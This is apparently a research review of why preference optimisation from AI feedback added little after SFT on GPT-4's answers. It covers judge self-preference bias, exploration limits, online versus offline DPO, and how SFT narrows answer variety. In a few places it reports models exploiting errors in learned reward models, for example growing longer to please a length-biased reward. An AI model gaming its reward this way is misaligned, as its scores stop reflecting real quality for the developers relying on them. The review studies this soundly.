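Using one model as both critic and evaluator should favour AI feedback, and AlpacaFarm shows how much it can overstate a method's performance. When people supplied both the training preferences and the scores, further optimisation eventually lowered the win rate, because the model was exploiting errors in the learned reward. The same happened with a varied pool of simulated judges and added noise. With one GPT-4 prompt in both roles, the decline disappeared, so methods appeared safe to optimise much further than they were. Some of the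 benefit was still real, since PPO trained on that single judge won 50% of comparisons judged by people, against 44% for the SFT model it started from.

That makes the null result in the strict test more striking, since feedback added little even when the student model was, in effect, learning from its own evaluator.

However, GPT-4 was also the teacher, which favours SFT. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts and another on Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to the same prompts. Both teachers then judged the two students against each other, and each tended to favour its own. The paper measured this bias as the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under both judges. On AlpacaEval 2, the figure was 18.4%. For two equally good students, that would mean each teacher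 gave its own student about 59% of the wins instead of 50%.

When the two models supplied preference labels for DPO instead of answers for SFT, the figure was only 2.7%. So scores were inflated far more when the evaluator was also the teacher than when it was also the critic. The effect isn't universal, since the SFT figure was just 1.4% when Llama 3.3 replaced Gemini. But it weakens the argument that the 2024 design was biased towards AI feedback, and the design may even have been biased against it.

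The bias seems to depend largely on style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features, the bias between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' scores with more reliable reference judgements to separate bias from real quality, and found that giving all the answers a common style reduced judges' preference for their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed prose altogether by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool. The models didn't know who had chosen each set, and their preference for their own choices disappeared. Fine-tuning on 46,000 of GPT-4's answers directly teaches a student GPT-4's style.

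These concerns also apply to newer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists position and length bias as persistent problems. But a biased judge can rank models correctly if the differences between them are large enough. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. All three ranked them in the same order, and Claude even placed GPT-4 Turbo above itself.

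Small differences between models are less reliable. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to one fine-tuned on 52,000, by 44.3% to 40.7%, but the simulated judges preferred the model fine-tuned on 52,000, by 39.2% to 36.7%.

### Win rate against average reward

A win rate measures how often a model beats the baseline but mostly ignores by how much. Suppose the baseline's answers always have a reward of 0. A narrow model always gives answers worth 1, so it wins 73% of the time. A wide model gives answers worth 2 in nine cases out of ten and an answer worth −10 in the tenth. Its average reward is lower, at 0.8, but it wins 79% of the time.

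The ranking can also flip the other way. A model whose answers are worth 0 half the time and 3 half the time has an average reward of 1.5 and a win rate of 73%. A model whose answers are always worth 1.2 has a lower average reward but wins 77% of the time, because extra reward adds few wins when an answer is already well above the baseline.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a score respects both the preferences and how often the model gives each answer only if it averages some increasing function of the preference probability. This condition allows both plain win rate, which averages the probability itself, and average reward, which under the Bradley–Terry model averages its log-odds, apart from a constant. The result therefore doesn't single out either measure as the correct one, but average reward gives far more weight to extreme answers.

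Sharma and colleagues suggest that SFT can produce a wider range of answers than preference optimisation. They note that a single very bad answer can greatly lower a model's expected reward while barely affecting its win rate. If 2% of the answers from a model fine-tuned on GPT-4's output were disastrous and DPO fixed every one, users might care a great deal, but the win rate would rise by at most 2 points, well within the noise.

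### What a flat score can't explain

Compression can shrink a better model's lead, but it can't put a worse model ahead. GPT-4 SFT matched or beat GPT-3.5 SFT followed by GPT-4's feedback on every base model. On Mistral 7B, GPT-4 SFT scored roughly 77% to 80%, compared with about 71% for the feedback pipeline. If GPT-4 had preferred the pipeline's answers, the pipeline would have scored higher even on a compressed scale, so the objection about compression doesn't undermine this part of the finding.

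A more serious threat to this finding is that GPT-4 is both teacher and evaluator. A bias like the one Li and colleagues measured could account for much of GPT-4 SFT's lead of 6 to 9 points. Models trained on GPT-3.5's data probably benefit too, since GPT-3.5 belongs to the same family as GPT-4, and that would reduce the difference in bias between the two recipes. Having Claude score the models trained on GPT-4's data, and GPT-4 score those trained on Claude's, would show how much of the lead remains. Until someone does that, the safer reading is that GPT-4 SFT did about as well as the weak-teacher pipeline, which still weakens the case for the extra stage.

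This bias affects the strict test less because both recipes learned from GPT-4's answers. The test should have shown a benefit as large as the one after GPT-3.5 SFT, despite compression and noise. It could have missed a benefit of a few points, or one confined to hard requests and rare failures. Detecting that would take more varied tests, such as the benchmarks later used for the open model Olmo 3.

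## Whether the model's own samples contain better answers

Sharma and colleagues suggest poor exploration as one reason a gain of 8 or 9 points would nearly vanish after GPT-4 SFT. The pairs that the critic labels may contain no answers good enough to learn from. Compression and noise can hide a few points, but they don't explain a difference that large.

Preference optimisation can't raise an answer from zero probability, as the formula for the best policy shows. An answer that appears once in a million samples will almost never be included in a preference pair. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise describes preference optimisation as mostly reweighting behaviour already available to the model.

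Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that a DPO update leaves a good answer's probability unchanged if that answer never appears in the preference pairs. This can only hold exactly in an idealised model whose answers don't affect one another. A real network uses the same parameters for every answer, so training on one clear explanation also makes similar explanations more likely, including some that no pair contained. A model can therefore generalise somewhat beyond its data.

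### A simulation with 100 answers

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the exploration problem with a simulated bandit, a task in which a learner makes one choice and receives a reward for it. The simulation has 100 possible answers, ranked by true reward. The teacher's answers centre on about the 80th percentile and the student's on about the 40th.

For SFT, the simulation draws 500,000 answers from the teacher and fits a policy to them. This averages 5,000 samples per possible answer, enough for the policy to copy the teacher almost exactly. For AI feedback, the simulation draws 500,000 pairs of answers from the student, labels them using the true reward and fits a reward model to the labels. It then computes the best policy for that reward model directly from the formula, with $\beta = 0.1$, so the result can't be due to poor optimisation.

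Feedback improved the student but left it well below the teacher. The SFT policy's answers varied more, yet their average reward was higher.

Imitation works better here because it starts from answers near the 80th percentile, while feedback can only select from answers the student already gives. Suppose, for illustration, that the student's answers follow a bell curve with an invented standard deviation of 8 percentile points. The 80th percentile is then five standard deviations above the student's average. The million answers in the 500,000 pairs would contain, on average, only 0.3 answers above it, so the critic would almost never receive a better answer, even though it could recognise one.

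In theory, a lower $\beta$ would help, because it puts more of the probability on the answers with the highest rewards. But the policy uses the learned reward, and the pairs contain little or no information about answers the student rarely gives, so past some point, lowering $\beta$ mainly amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates one of these rare answers by 0.5, the error multiplies the answer's weight in the formula by about 150 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.05$.

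Both answers in each of the simulation's pairs come from the student, whereas in the real experiments Sharma and colleagues paired each of the student's answers with one from the teacher. This difference matters little to the argument when GPT-3.5 was the teacher, because those pairs contained answers from GPT-3.5 and a model trained to imitate it, but none from GPT-4. The simulation therefore gives a good explanation of why SFT on GPT-4's answers could beat GPT-4's feedback on a weaker student.

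In the strict test, every pair contained an answer from GPT-4, so the data had plenty of good answers. It lacked answers *better* than GPT-4's, apart from any the student happened to produce. Pan and colleagues' analysis shows what DPO might do with such pairs. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of preferred answers and $\pi_l$ for the distribution of rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

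$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$$

If the critic always picks GPT-4's answer over the student's, the rejected answers all come from the SFT model, so $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{SFT}}$. At $\beta = 1$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ cancel, leaving only $\pi_w$, the distribution of GPT-4's answers. SFT on GPT-4's answers has the same target.

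In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified, linear form of SPIN has the same average update as SFT. SPIN is a method that treats a teacher's answer as preferred and a fresh sample from the student as rejected. Together, these results suggest that DPO on those pairs may have been an indirect way to imitate GPT-4, which would help explain why the full pipeline only matched plain SFT in the strict test.

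The match is only approximate. Sharma and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which raises the ratio in the formula to the 20th power. The ideal policy would therefore exaggerate the differences between GPT-4's answers and the student's instead of reproducing GPT-4's distribution. GPT-4 presumably also preferred the student's answer in some pairs, and plain SFT doesn't use the information in those labels.

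### How much reweighting can gain

A simple case shows what determines the gain when the critic is accurate. Suppose that the rewards of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Preference optimisation multiplies the density at each reward $r$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Completing the square gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{r}{\beta}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(r - (m + s^2/\beta)\big)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

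The result is another bell curve of the same width, with mean $m + s^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their means, divided by $2s^2$, so

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{(s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a model whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 gains 2.0 in reward, with a KL divergence of 2.0 from its starting point. A model with a standard deviation of 0.5 gains only a quarter as much, 0.5, with a KL divergence of 0.5. If a developer lowered $\beta$ to 0.25, the second model could move as far from its starting point as the first did, but it would still gain only 1.0.

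The same formulas show why the simulated student falls short. If the spread is still the invented 8 places, and the true reward rises by 0.025 with each place, then $s = 0.2$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the student gains 0.4 in reward, or 16 places, and moves from 40 to 56. Reaching 80 would require $\beta = 0.04$. The new policy would then be centred five standard deviations above the old one, on answers that are rare in the reward model's training data.

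The expression for the gain doesn't include the starting mean $m$, so with an accurate critic, a strong model should gain as much reward as a weak one if their answers vary equally in quality. The exploration account therefore explains why feedback helps a weak student less than imitating a strong teacher does, but it needs a further assumption about the student or the critic to explain why feedback adds so little to a strong student.

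The strong student's answers may vary less in quality. Based on the scores for Mistral 7B, feedback after GPT-3.5 SFT increased reward by about 0.63. If GPT-4 SFT left the model with half as much spread, the same $\beta$ would give a gain of about 0.16. That would raise a 78% win rate by 2.6 points, a change that could easily go undetected on AlpacaEval. So even a moderate loss of variety during SFT could produce the near-zero result in the strict test.

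Better answers might also be rare. A bell curve has no upper limit, but the rewards on many tasks do. Suppose a question has one correct answer, worth a reward of 1, and every wrong answer is worth 0. At $\beta = 0.5$, a model that is right half the time improves to 88%. A model that is already right 95% of the time improves to 99%, a gain of only 4 points, because it could gain at most 5. On open-ended prompts, the limit may come from the student's own ability. If it can imitate GPT-4's usual answers but lacks the knowledge to improve on them, few of its samples will score much above its average, and reweighting them will produce little improvement.

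The critic could also make mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the critic's scores and the true rewards, and let $K$ be the KL divergence that the developer allows. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the true gain is

$$\text{gain} = \rho\, s\, \sqrt{2K}$$

With $s = 1$ and $K = 2$, the gain falls from 2.0 to 1.0 as $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.5. Good answers are also harder to tell apart than bad ones (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, 2024), so $\rho$ may fall as the student improves. But critic error is a less convincing explanation of the strict test, because GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator there, and its preferences defined success on the benchmark even where a person would have disagreed. Critic error could explain the result only if GPT-4 chose almost at random between similar answers, or if DPO failed to learn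 GPT-4's preferences well.

### What fresh samples add

DPO on a fixed set of pairs, as in the 2024 study, is *offline*. In *online* preference optimisation, such as PPO, the model learns from judgements of answers it generates during training.

The simulated student shows why this could matter. One round of feedback moves it from 40 to 56. If the critic then labels pairs of the student's new answers, which are centred on 56, a second round moves it to 72. A third takes it to 88, past the teacher. With a perfect reward model, one round at a third of the original $\beta$ would also have reached 88. Going in steps helps because each round's labels cover the answers the model now gives, which keeps the learned reward accurate on those answers.

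*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this. If each batch of new samples is large enough, every update produces a model whose samples cover the target better, which reduces the error of the next update, without any deliberate search for unusual answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) similarly argues that offline DPO can reach its lowest loss by suppressing the rejected answers in the dataset, leaving bad answers that were never sampled as likely as before. New samples bring those answers into the preference pairs.

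Guo and colleagues ran an early test at the same time as the 2024 study. At each training step, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote two answers, the largest version picked the better one, and DPO immediately updated the smaller model. Human raters preferred this online model's summaries of Reddit posts to those of an offline DPO model in 64% of comparisons, and the offline model's in 8%. On requests for help, the figures were 59% and 20%.

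However, the comparison changed the source of the labels as well as the samples. The offline model learned from older human labels, while the online model learned from PaLM 2's labels. Fresh samples didn't make up for a weaker critic on the summarization task. When Guo and colleagues used smaller critics, the online model's win rate against the offline model, as judged by Gemini Pro, fell from 82% with the largest critic to 47% with the medium-sized critic and 36% with a critic the size of the student.

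*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed that confound by deriving both methods' training signals from the same preference data. Across four tasks, the online method usually reached higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. With both methods, performance eventually fell as the trained model moved further from the SFT model, because training exploited errors in the learned preferences.

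Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training outperforms offline training simply because its data contains more varied answers. They saved every labelled pair of answers from an online run and trained a new model offline on the same pairs in random order. On three of the four tasks, this did little to close the gap between offline and online training. Evidently the order mattered, because a pair was more useful when its answers resembled what the model was producing at the time.

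They also built an offline dataset entirely from the final online models' answers, which were much better than the SFT model's. Training on it improved the SFT model only slightly. This is a problem for a simple version of the exploration account, in which the pairs only need to contain better answers. Data close to the starting model's own output helped more. In their setting, however, Sharma and colleagues found that pairs that included a teacher's answer produced better models than pairs of the student's own answers.

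Swamy and colleagues controlled the comparison even more tightly, using the open Pythia models and the same kind of Reddit summaries. Offline and online DPO started from the same SFT model and used the same settings. The online version sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. It clearly outperformed offline DPO, even though its reward model was trained on the same preferences that offline DPO used, with no additional human judgements.

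Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO. That model's samples must still have included summaries better than its typical ones, and a reward model trained on the old labels could identify them. Swamy and colleagues think this works because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. They found less support for the idea that more samples help by themselves, since nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely raised the win rate.

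### When the starting model is already strong

More recent comparisons start with better models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored its answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst answer to each. The original model wrote all the answers in the offline version, while the model being trained wrote new ones at every step in the online version.

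On AlpacaEval 2, the original model had a length-controlled win rate of 27.3%. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, and online DPO to 83.1%. Refreshing the sampling model every ten steps did nearly as well, at 81.6%. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the improvements were smaller: offline DPO raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.4%, and online DPO to 62.8%.

Some of this improvement may reflect the reward model's biases. The model's answers grew longer during online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. The online model's accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics test also fell, from 47.4% to 35.0%. But in a separate mathematics experiment, they used a program to check the final answers, so there was no learned reward to exploit. Offline DPO raised MATH500 accuracy to 53.7%, and online DPO raised it to 58.7%. The original model's samples contained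 correct solutions that it didn't give reliably, and training made them more common.

This is good evidence that a capable assistant can still gain from its own samples. It differs from the strict test because the reward model that scored the answers did not generate Llama's training data. None of these studies used fresh samples to train a model that had already been fine-tuned on its critic's answers. The 2024 study's only online test used PPO on a Mistral 7B model that had been trained on GPT-3.5 outputs.

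Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, compared strong and weak starting models. They trained each with DPO, either on answers from UltraFeedback or on the model's own samples, and labelled both sets of answers with the same small preference model. The table shows the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Starting model | Before | After DPO on outside answers | After DPO on its own samples |
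|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr after SFT and DPO on outside answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama, the strongest model at the start, gained three times as much from its own samples as from outside answers. Zephyr's SFT model, which had learned from ChatGPT, at first gained more from outside answers. After one round of training on those answers, it gained 12.5 points from its own samples and 3.0 from outside answers. Differences in architecture or pretraining can't explain this reversal, because it happened within one model. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, gained little from either source.

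Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers from other sources, and later needs high-quality answers close to its own. This could reconcile Tang and colleagues' result with Sharma and colleagues' 2024 finding that teacher answers improved the pairs, since the student models in the 2024 study had seen only 4,600 SFT examples. It also suggests that offline pairs built around GPT-4's answers were a poor way to improve a student that GPT-4 had already taught. If such a student is more like Llama or the later Zephyr than the early Zephyr, its own fresh samples would have been a better source of answers.

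But good answers among a model's samples don't guarantee a large gain. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models trained with several alternatives to the usual SFT loss, both before and after reinforcement learning. One of its measures was pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. Even with a large K, the models' pass@K ranking before reinforcement learning didn't always match their ranking afterwards. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the training method with the best scores before reinforcement learning led to the worst model afterwards, below ordinary SFT.

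## How supervised training narrows a model's range of answers

A student model trained on GPT-4's answers may give better answers on average but with less variation in quality, which leaves preference optimisation less to choose from. In the bell-curve example, halving the spread in answer quality made the gain from feedback almost undetectable. Most of the evidence on whether SFT on a strong teacher narrows this spread comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

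The SFT loss gives a reason to expect this narrowing. Suppose a question has two good explanations, and GPT-4 gives each of them half the time. If the SFT set contains many of GPT-4's answers to that question, the loss is lowest when the student also gives each explanation half the time. But most SFT sets contain only one answer per prompt, so the loss keeps falling until the student gives that explanation every time. Training on thousands of related prompts teaches the student some of the teacher's variety, so it rarely reaches this extreme, but repeated passes over a small dataset bring it closer.

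The average answer can improve as the range narrows. A base model's answers vary from excellent to useless, and training it to imitate a good teacher's usual answers removes most of the useless ones. It may also remove some unusual answers that were right.

### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how undecided a model is about the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 0.69. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.06.

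In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tracked average entropy while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, entropy dropped markedly after each pass over the data, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

Entropy treats a difference in wording like a difference in quality. A model that can phrase one wrong argument in fifty ways has high entropy but gives a critic nothing to prefer. For problems with checkable answers, pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ samples, comes closer to what later training needs. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, estimate it from $n$ samples per problem, of which $c$ are correct:

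$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 73%.

Pass@k can fall while average accuracy (pass@1) rises. For example, a hypothetical model with a 30% chance of solving any problem has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 of 99.7%. A second hypothetical model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. The second model does better with one attempt, but reinforcement learning on its samples would not improve it, because its answers to any one problem all earn the same reward.

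Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this in *PriFT* when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 worked solutions. Across five mathematics tests, plain SFT raised average accuracy from 21.0% to 23.5% but lowered pass@16 from 64.1% to 55.5%. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token, raised average accuracy to 35.9% but lowered pass@16 even more, to 53.9%.

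DFT gives more weight to tokens the model already expects, which makes them more likely and increases their weight further. Surprising tokens have little effect on training. After DFT, the model was almost certain of its next token at a large fraction of positions.

SFT doesn't have to narrow a model this way. PriFT, the method the paper proposes, breaks the loop by taking its weights from a copy of the model frozen before SFT. In one version, PriFT-mass, the frozen copy is used only to select which tokens to train on. Trained on the same solutions, a model using this version averaged 40.7% and reached a pass@16 of 69.6%, both higher than before SFT. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, also cites studies in which SFT increased the range of problems a model could solve.

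### Why nearly equal rewards teach little

Reinforcement learning follows the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises average reward fastest. For a prompt on which the model's average reward is $V$, the gradient is

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Each sampled answer's probability rises or falls according to how far its reward is above or below the average. If all the likely answers get about the same reward, their probabilities change little, whether that reward is high or low.

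A model with one parameter $\theta$ makes the size of the effect clear. Let it answer correctly with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

which is also the variance of the reward. The gradient is 0.25 when the model is right half the time. When the model is right 95% of the time, or only 5%, the gradient is 0.0475, less than a fifth as large.

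*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gradient for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the answer length and the network. The gradient is therefore small when the model's answers to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward. PPO has the same problem. SFT generally doesn't, because its gradient can stay large as long as the model is still unlikely to produce the training answer.

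Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, build on that bound:

1. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers a language model gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers, so it depends on the student as well as the reward model.
2. When reward variance is low, the gradient is small. The higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.
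3. The time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount therefore grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. This applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.
4. Accuracy depends only on ranking. A reward model can rank every pair correctly but give all the likely answers almost the same score, and training with it can then be arbitrarily slow. A less accurate reward model that separates the answers more widely can work better.
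5. A reward model may separate one student's answers well and another's hardly at all, so the best choice depends on the starting model.

If this carries over to the 2024 study, GPT-4 could have easily distinguished between the answers of a student model trained on GPT-3.5's outputs, but barely distinguished between those of a student trained on GPT-4's outputs, without being any less accurate as a judge. However, the proofs of the last two steps assume a simplified model in which every answer has its own adjustable parameter.

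The theorem sets a minimum training time. Halving the spread of rewards cuts the variance to a quarter, which multiplies that minimum by $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. The real slowdown could be larger, but this bound alone can't explain a gain close to zero, since a developer could train for longer. However long training runs, the best policy at a given $\beta$ also gains less when the starting model's rewards are less spread out.

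In 2025 experiments, Razin and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on UltraFeedback prompts with several reward models, and used a separate, high-quality reward model as the ground truth. After one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. A perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were close together produced slower progress than less accurate ones. When they repeated the experiment with other starting models, the best reward model depended on the starting model. Because the rewards were learned judgements of open-ended answers, these experiments are closer to AI feedback than tests with checked answers are. But most of the differences in variance came from changing the reward model, and only the experiment with several starting models changed the model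 being trained.

SFT can also increase reward variance. In the 2023 study, Razin and colleagues examined seven older text-generation datasets with the small models GPT-2 and T5. On three of the datasets, the pretrained model gave only answers of about the same low quality to many prompts. Reinforcement learning made little progress on those prompts until some SFT had made better answers likely. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. So a little SFT can introduce good answers alongside the bad ones, but a lot more may make the answers too similar.

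### The same reinforcement learning after different SFT

A stronger SFT model may gain less from reinforcement learning simply because it has less room to improve. It is a worse starting point only if it also performs worse after that training than a model that started weaker.

Most experiments that separate these outcomes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

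Wang and colleagues applied one such variant after plain SFT, DFT and PriFT, with identical settings for each base model. The starting scores below are the final scores minus the reported gains.

| Base model and SFT method | Average before | Pass@16 before | Average after | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, plain SFT | 17.8% | 50.3% | 32.2% | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT | 31.4% | 54.2% | 35.2% | 3.8 |
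| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PriFT-mass | 32.7% | 64.5% | 39.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, plain SFT | 23.2% | 55.0% | 42.7% | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT | 36.4% | 57.4% | 39.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 65.6% | 47.7% | 8.4 |

DFT started much higher than plain SFT on both base models but gained far less afterwards. It finished 3 points ahead of plain SFT on the smaller model and 3 points behind on the larger one. A lack of room to improve can't explain the larger model's result, because plain SFT reached a higher score with the same training. PriFT-mass started and finished highest on both models, even though it gained less than half as much as plain SFT.

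The gap between average accuracy and pass@16 fits these results better than pass@16 alone. DFT had a slightly higher pass@16 than plain SFT before reinforcement learning, yet it gained much less. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the gap was 32 points after plain SFT, 26 after PriFT-mass and 21 after DFT, in the same order as the gains. A large gap means the model solves many problems only sometimes, and those are the problems on which rewards vary.

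Part of the large later gain for the plain SFT model also came from recovering what SFT had lost. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 29.9% on these tests before any fine-tuning. SFT lowered that by nearly 7 points, and about a third of the later gain only made up that loss. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar recovery in a card game where the model combines four cards to make 24. On a version with changed card values, Llama-3.2-11B's success rate peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 15.4%. If SFT went on too long, reinforcement learning could no longer restore the lost ability.

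Another change to the SFT stage is Zhu and colleagues' proximal SFT, which uses a rule from PPO: once an update has raised a token's probability by more than a set ratio, that token stops contributing to the gradient. This keeps entropy steadier. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 48.0% to 52.4% when reinforcement learning followed ordinary SFT, and from 47.0% to 53.3% when the same reinforcement learning followed proximal SFT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 36.8% to 40.5% with ordinary SFT and from 35.9% to 41.8% with proximal SFT. On both models, proximal SFT started lower and finished higher, though the final differences were only about a point.

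*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* is the best evidence that a model that is stronger after supervised fine-tuning can remain stronger after reinforcement learning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on datasets of different sizes, made up of solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The gap between two of the resulting models on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6 after reinforcement learning. Given the sampling error they report, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

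Their comparison with version 1.0 is more convincing. Version 1.0 applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to a weaker SFT model built on the same base model. On the 2024 AIME, the weaker model gained 13.5 points and reached 69.0%, while the stronger one gained 10.6 and reached 72.6%. On the 2025 AIME, the stronger model gained more, 16.4 points against 14.6, and finished 11 points ahead. It also finished ahead on two sets of programming problems, with smaller gains.

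The stronger SFT model had learned from 2.2 million solutions to about 383,000 prompts, or nearly six per prompt. Several solutions to one problem give the model different approaches to imitate, so training on them should narrow its range of answers less than repeated training on a single answer would.

Kang and colleagues studied when SFT scores fail to predict performance after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO. Eight passes over a dataset gave better SFT scores than two passes but visibly worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly but led to lower final scores than training on a random selection. Repetition wasn't always harmful, since two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

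Better SFT models generally reached higher final accuracy, though. When Kang and colleagues varied the choice of SFT examples, the rank correlation between SFT accuracy and final accuracy was about 0.7 for both Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. Pass@64 predicted final accuracy much better, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

When they varied the number of examples and passes, loss on held-out solutions also predicted the later gains, which shrank as the loss rose. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly recommends starting reinforcement learning when that loss reaches its minimum. It also concludes that more SFT data raises the ceiling on final performance.

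A developer can partly make up for low variety by raising the *temperature* during sampling, which flattens the model's probabilities so that unlikely tokens appear more often. Liu and colleagues ran one stage of reinforcement learning on their 62.0% model at three temperatures. It reached 64.6% on the 2024 AIME at a temperature of 0.6, 67.6% at 0.85 and 65.3% at 1.0. The model explored too little at 0.6, and its answers were worse at the start of training at 1.0. Raising the temperature can't help much if the other answers are just as bad, which may be why Razin and colleagues found it inadequate in their 2023 experiments on models that had not had any SFT.

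### From checked answers to a critic's preferences

Nearly all these comparisons use rewards that a program assigns by checking a final answer or running code. For the results to carry over to AI feedback, SFT on a strong teacher's outputs has to reduce the spread in quality *as the critic judges it*. Lower entropy or pass@k on mathematics problems doesn't establish that. Two fluent answers to a request for travel advice can both be acceptable and still differ in ways that affect GPT-4's judgment.

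The critic also has to become less informative as the answers converge. A program that checks answers gives two correct solutions the same reward. A critic that must choose between them still picks one, so when the answers vary little, it keeps producing labels, but they are close to random. GRPO can amplify this noise because it usually divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which turns tiny score differences into full-sized training signals.

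The gradient argument applies to answers the student samples itself, but every pair in the strict test included an answer from GPT-4. The spread of the student's own answers therefore mattered less than their distance from GPT-4's, although good imitation would shrink that distance too. The students had also trained on only about 4,600 answers before DPO, compared with 100,000 in the PriFT experiments. A direct check would be to sample 16 answers per prompt from Mistral 7B after GPT-3.5 SFT and after GPT-4 SFT, have GPT-4 score them, and compare the standard deviations of the scores.

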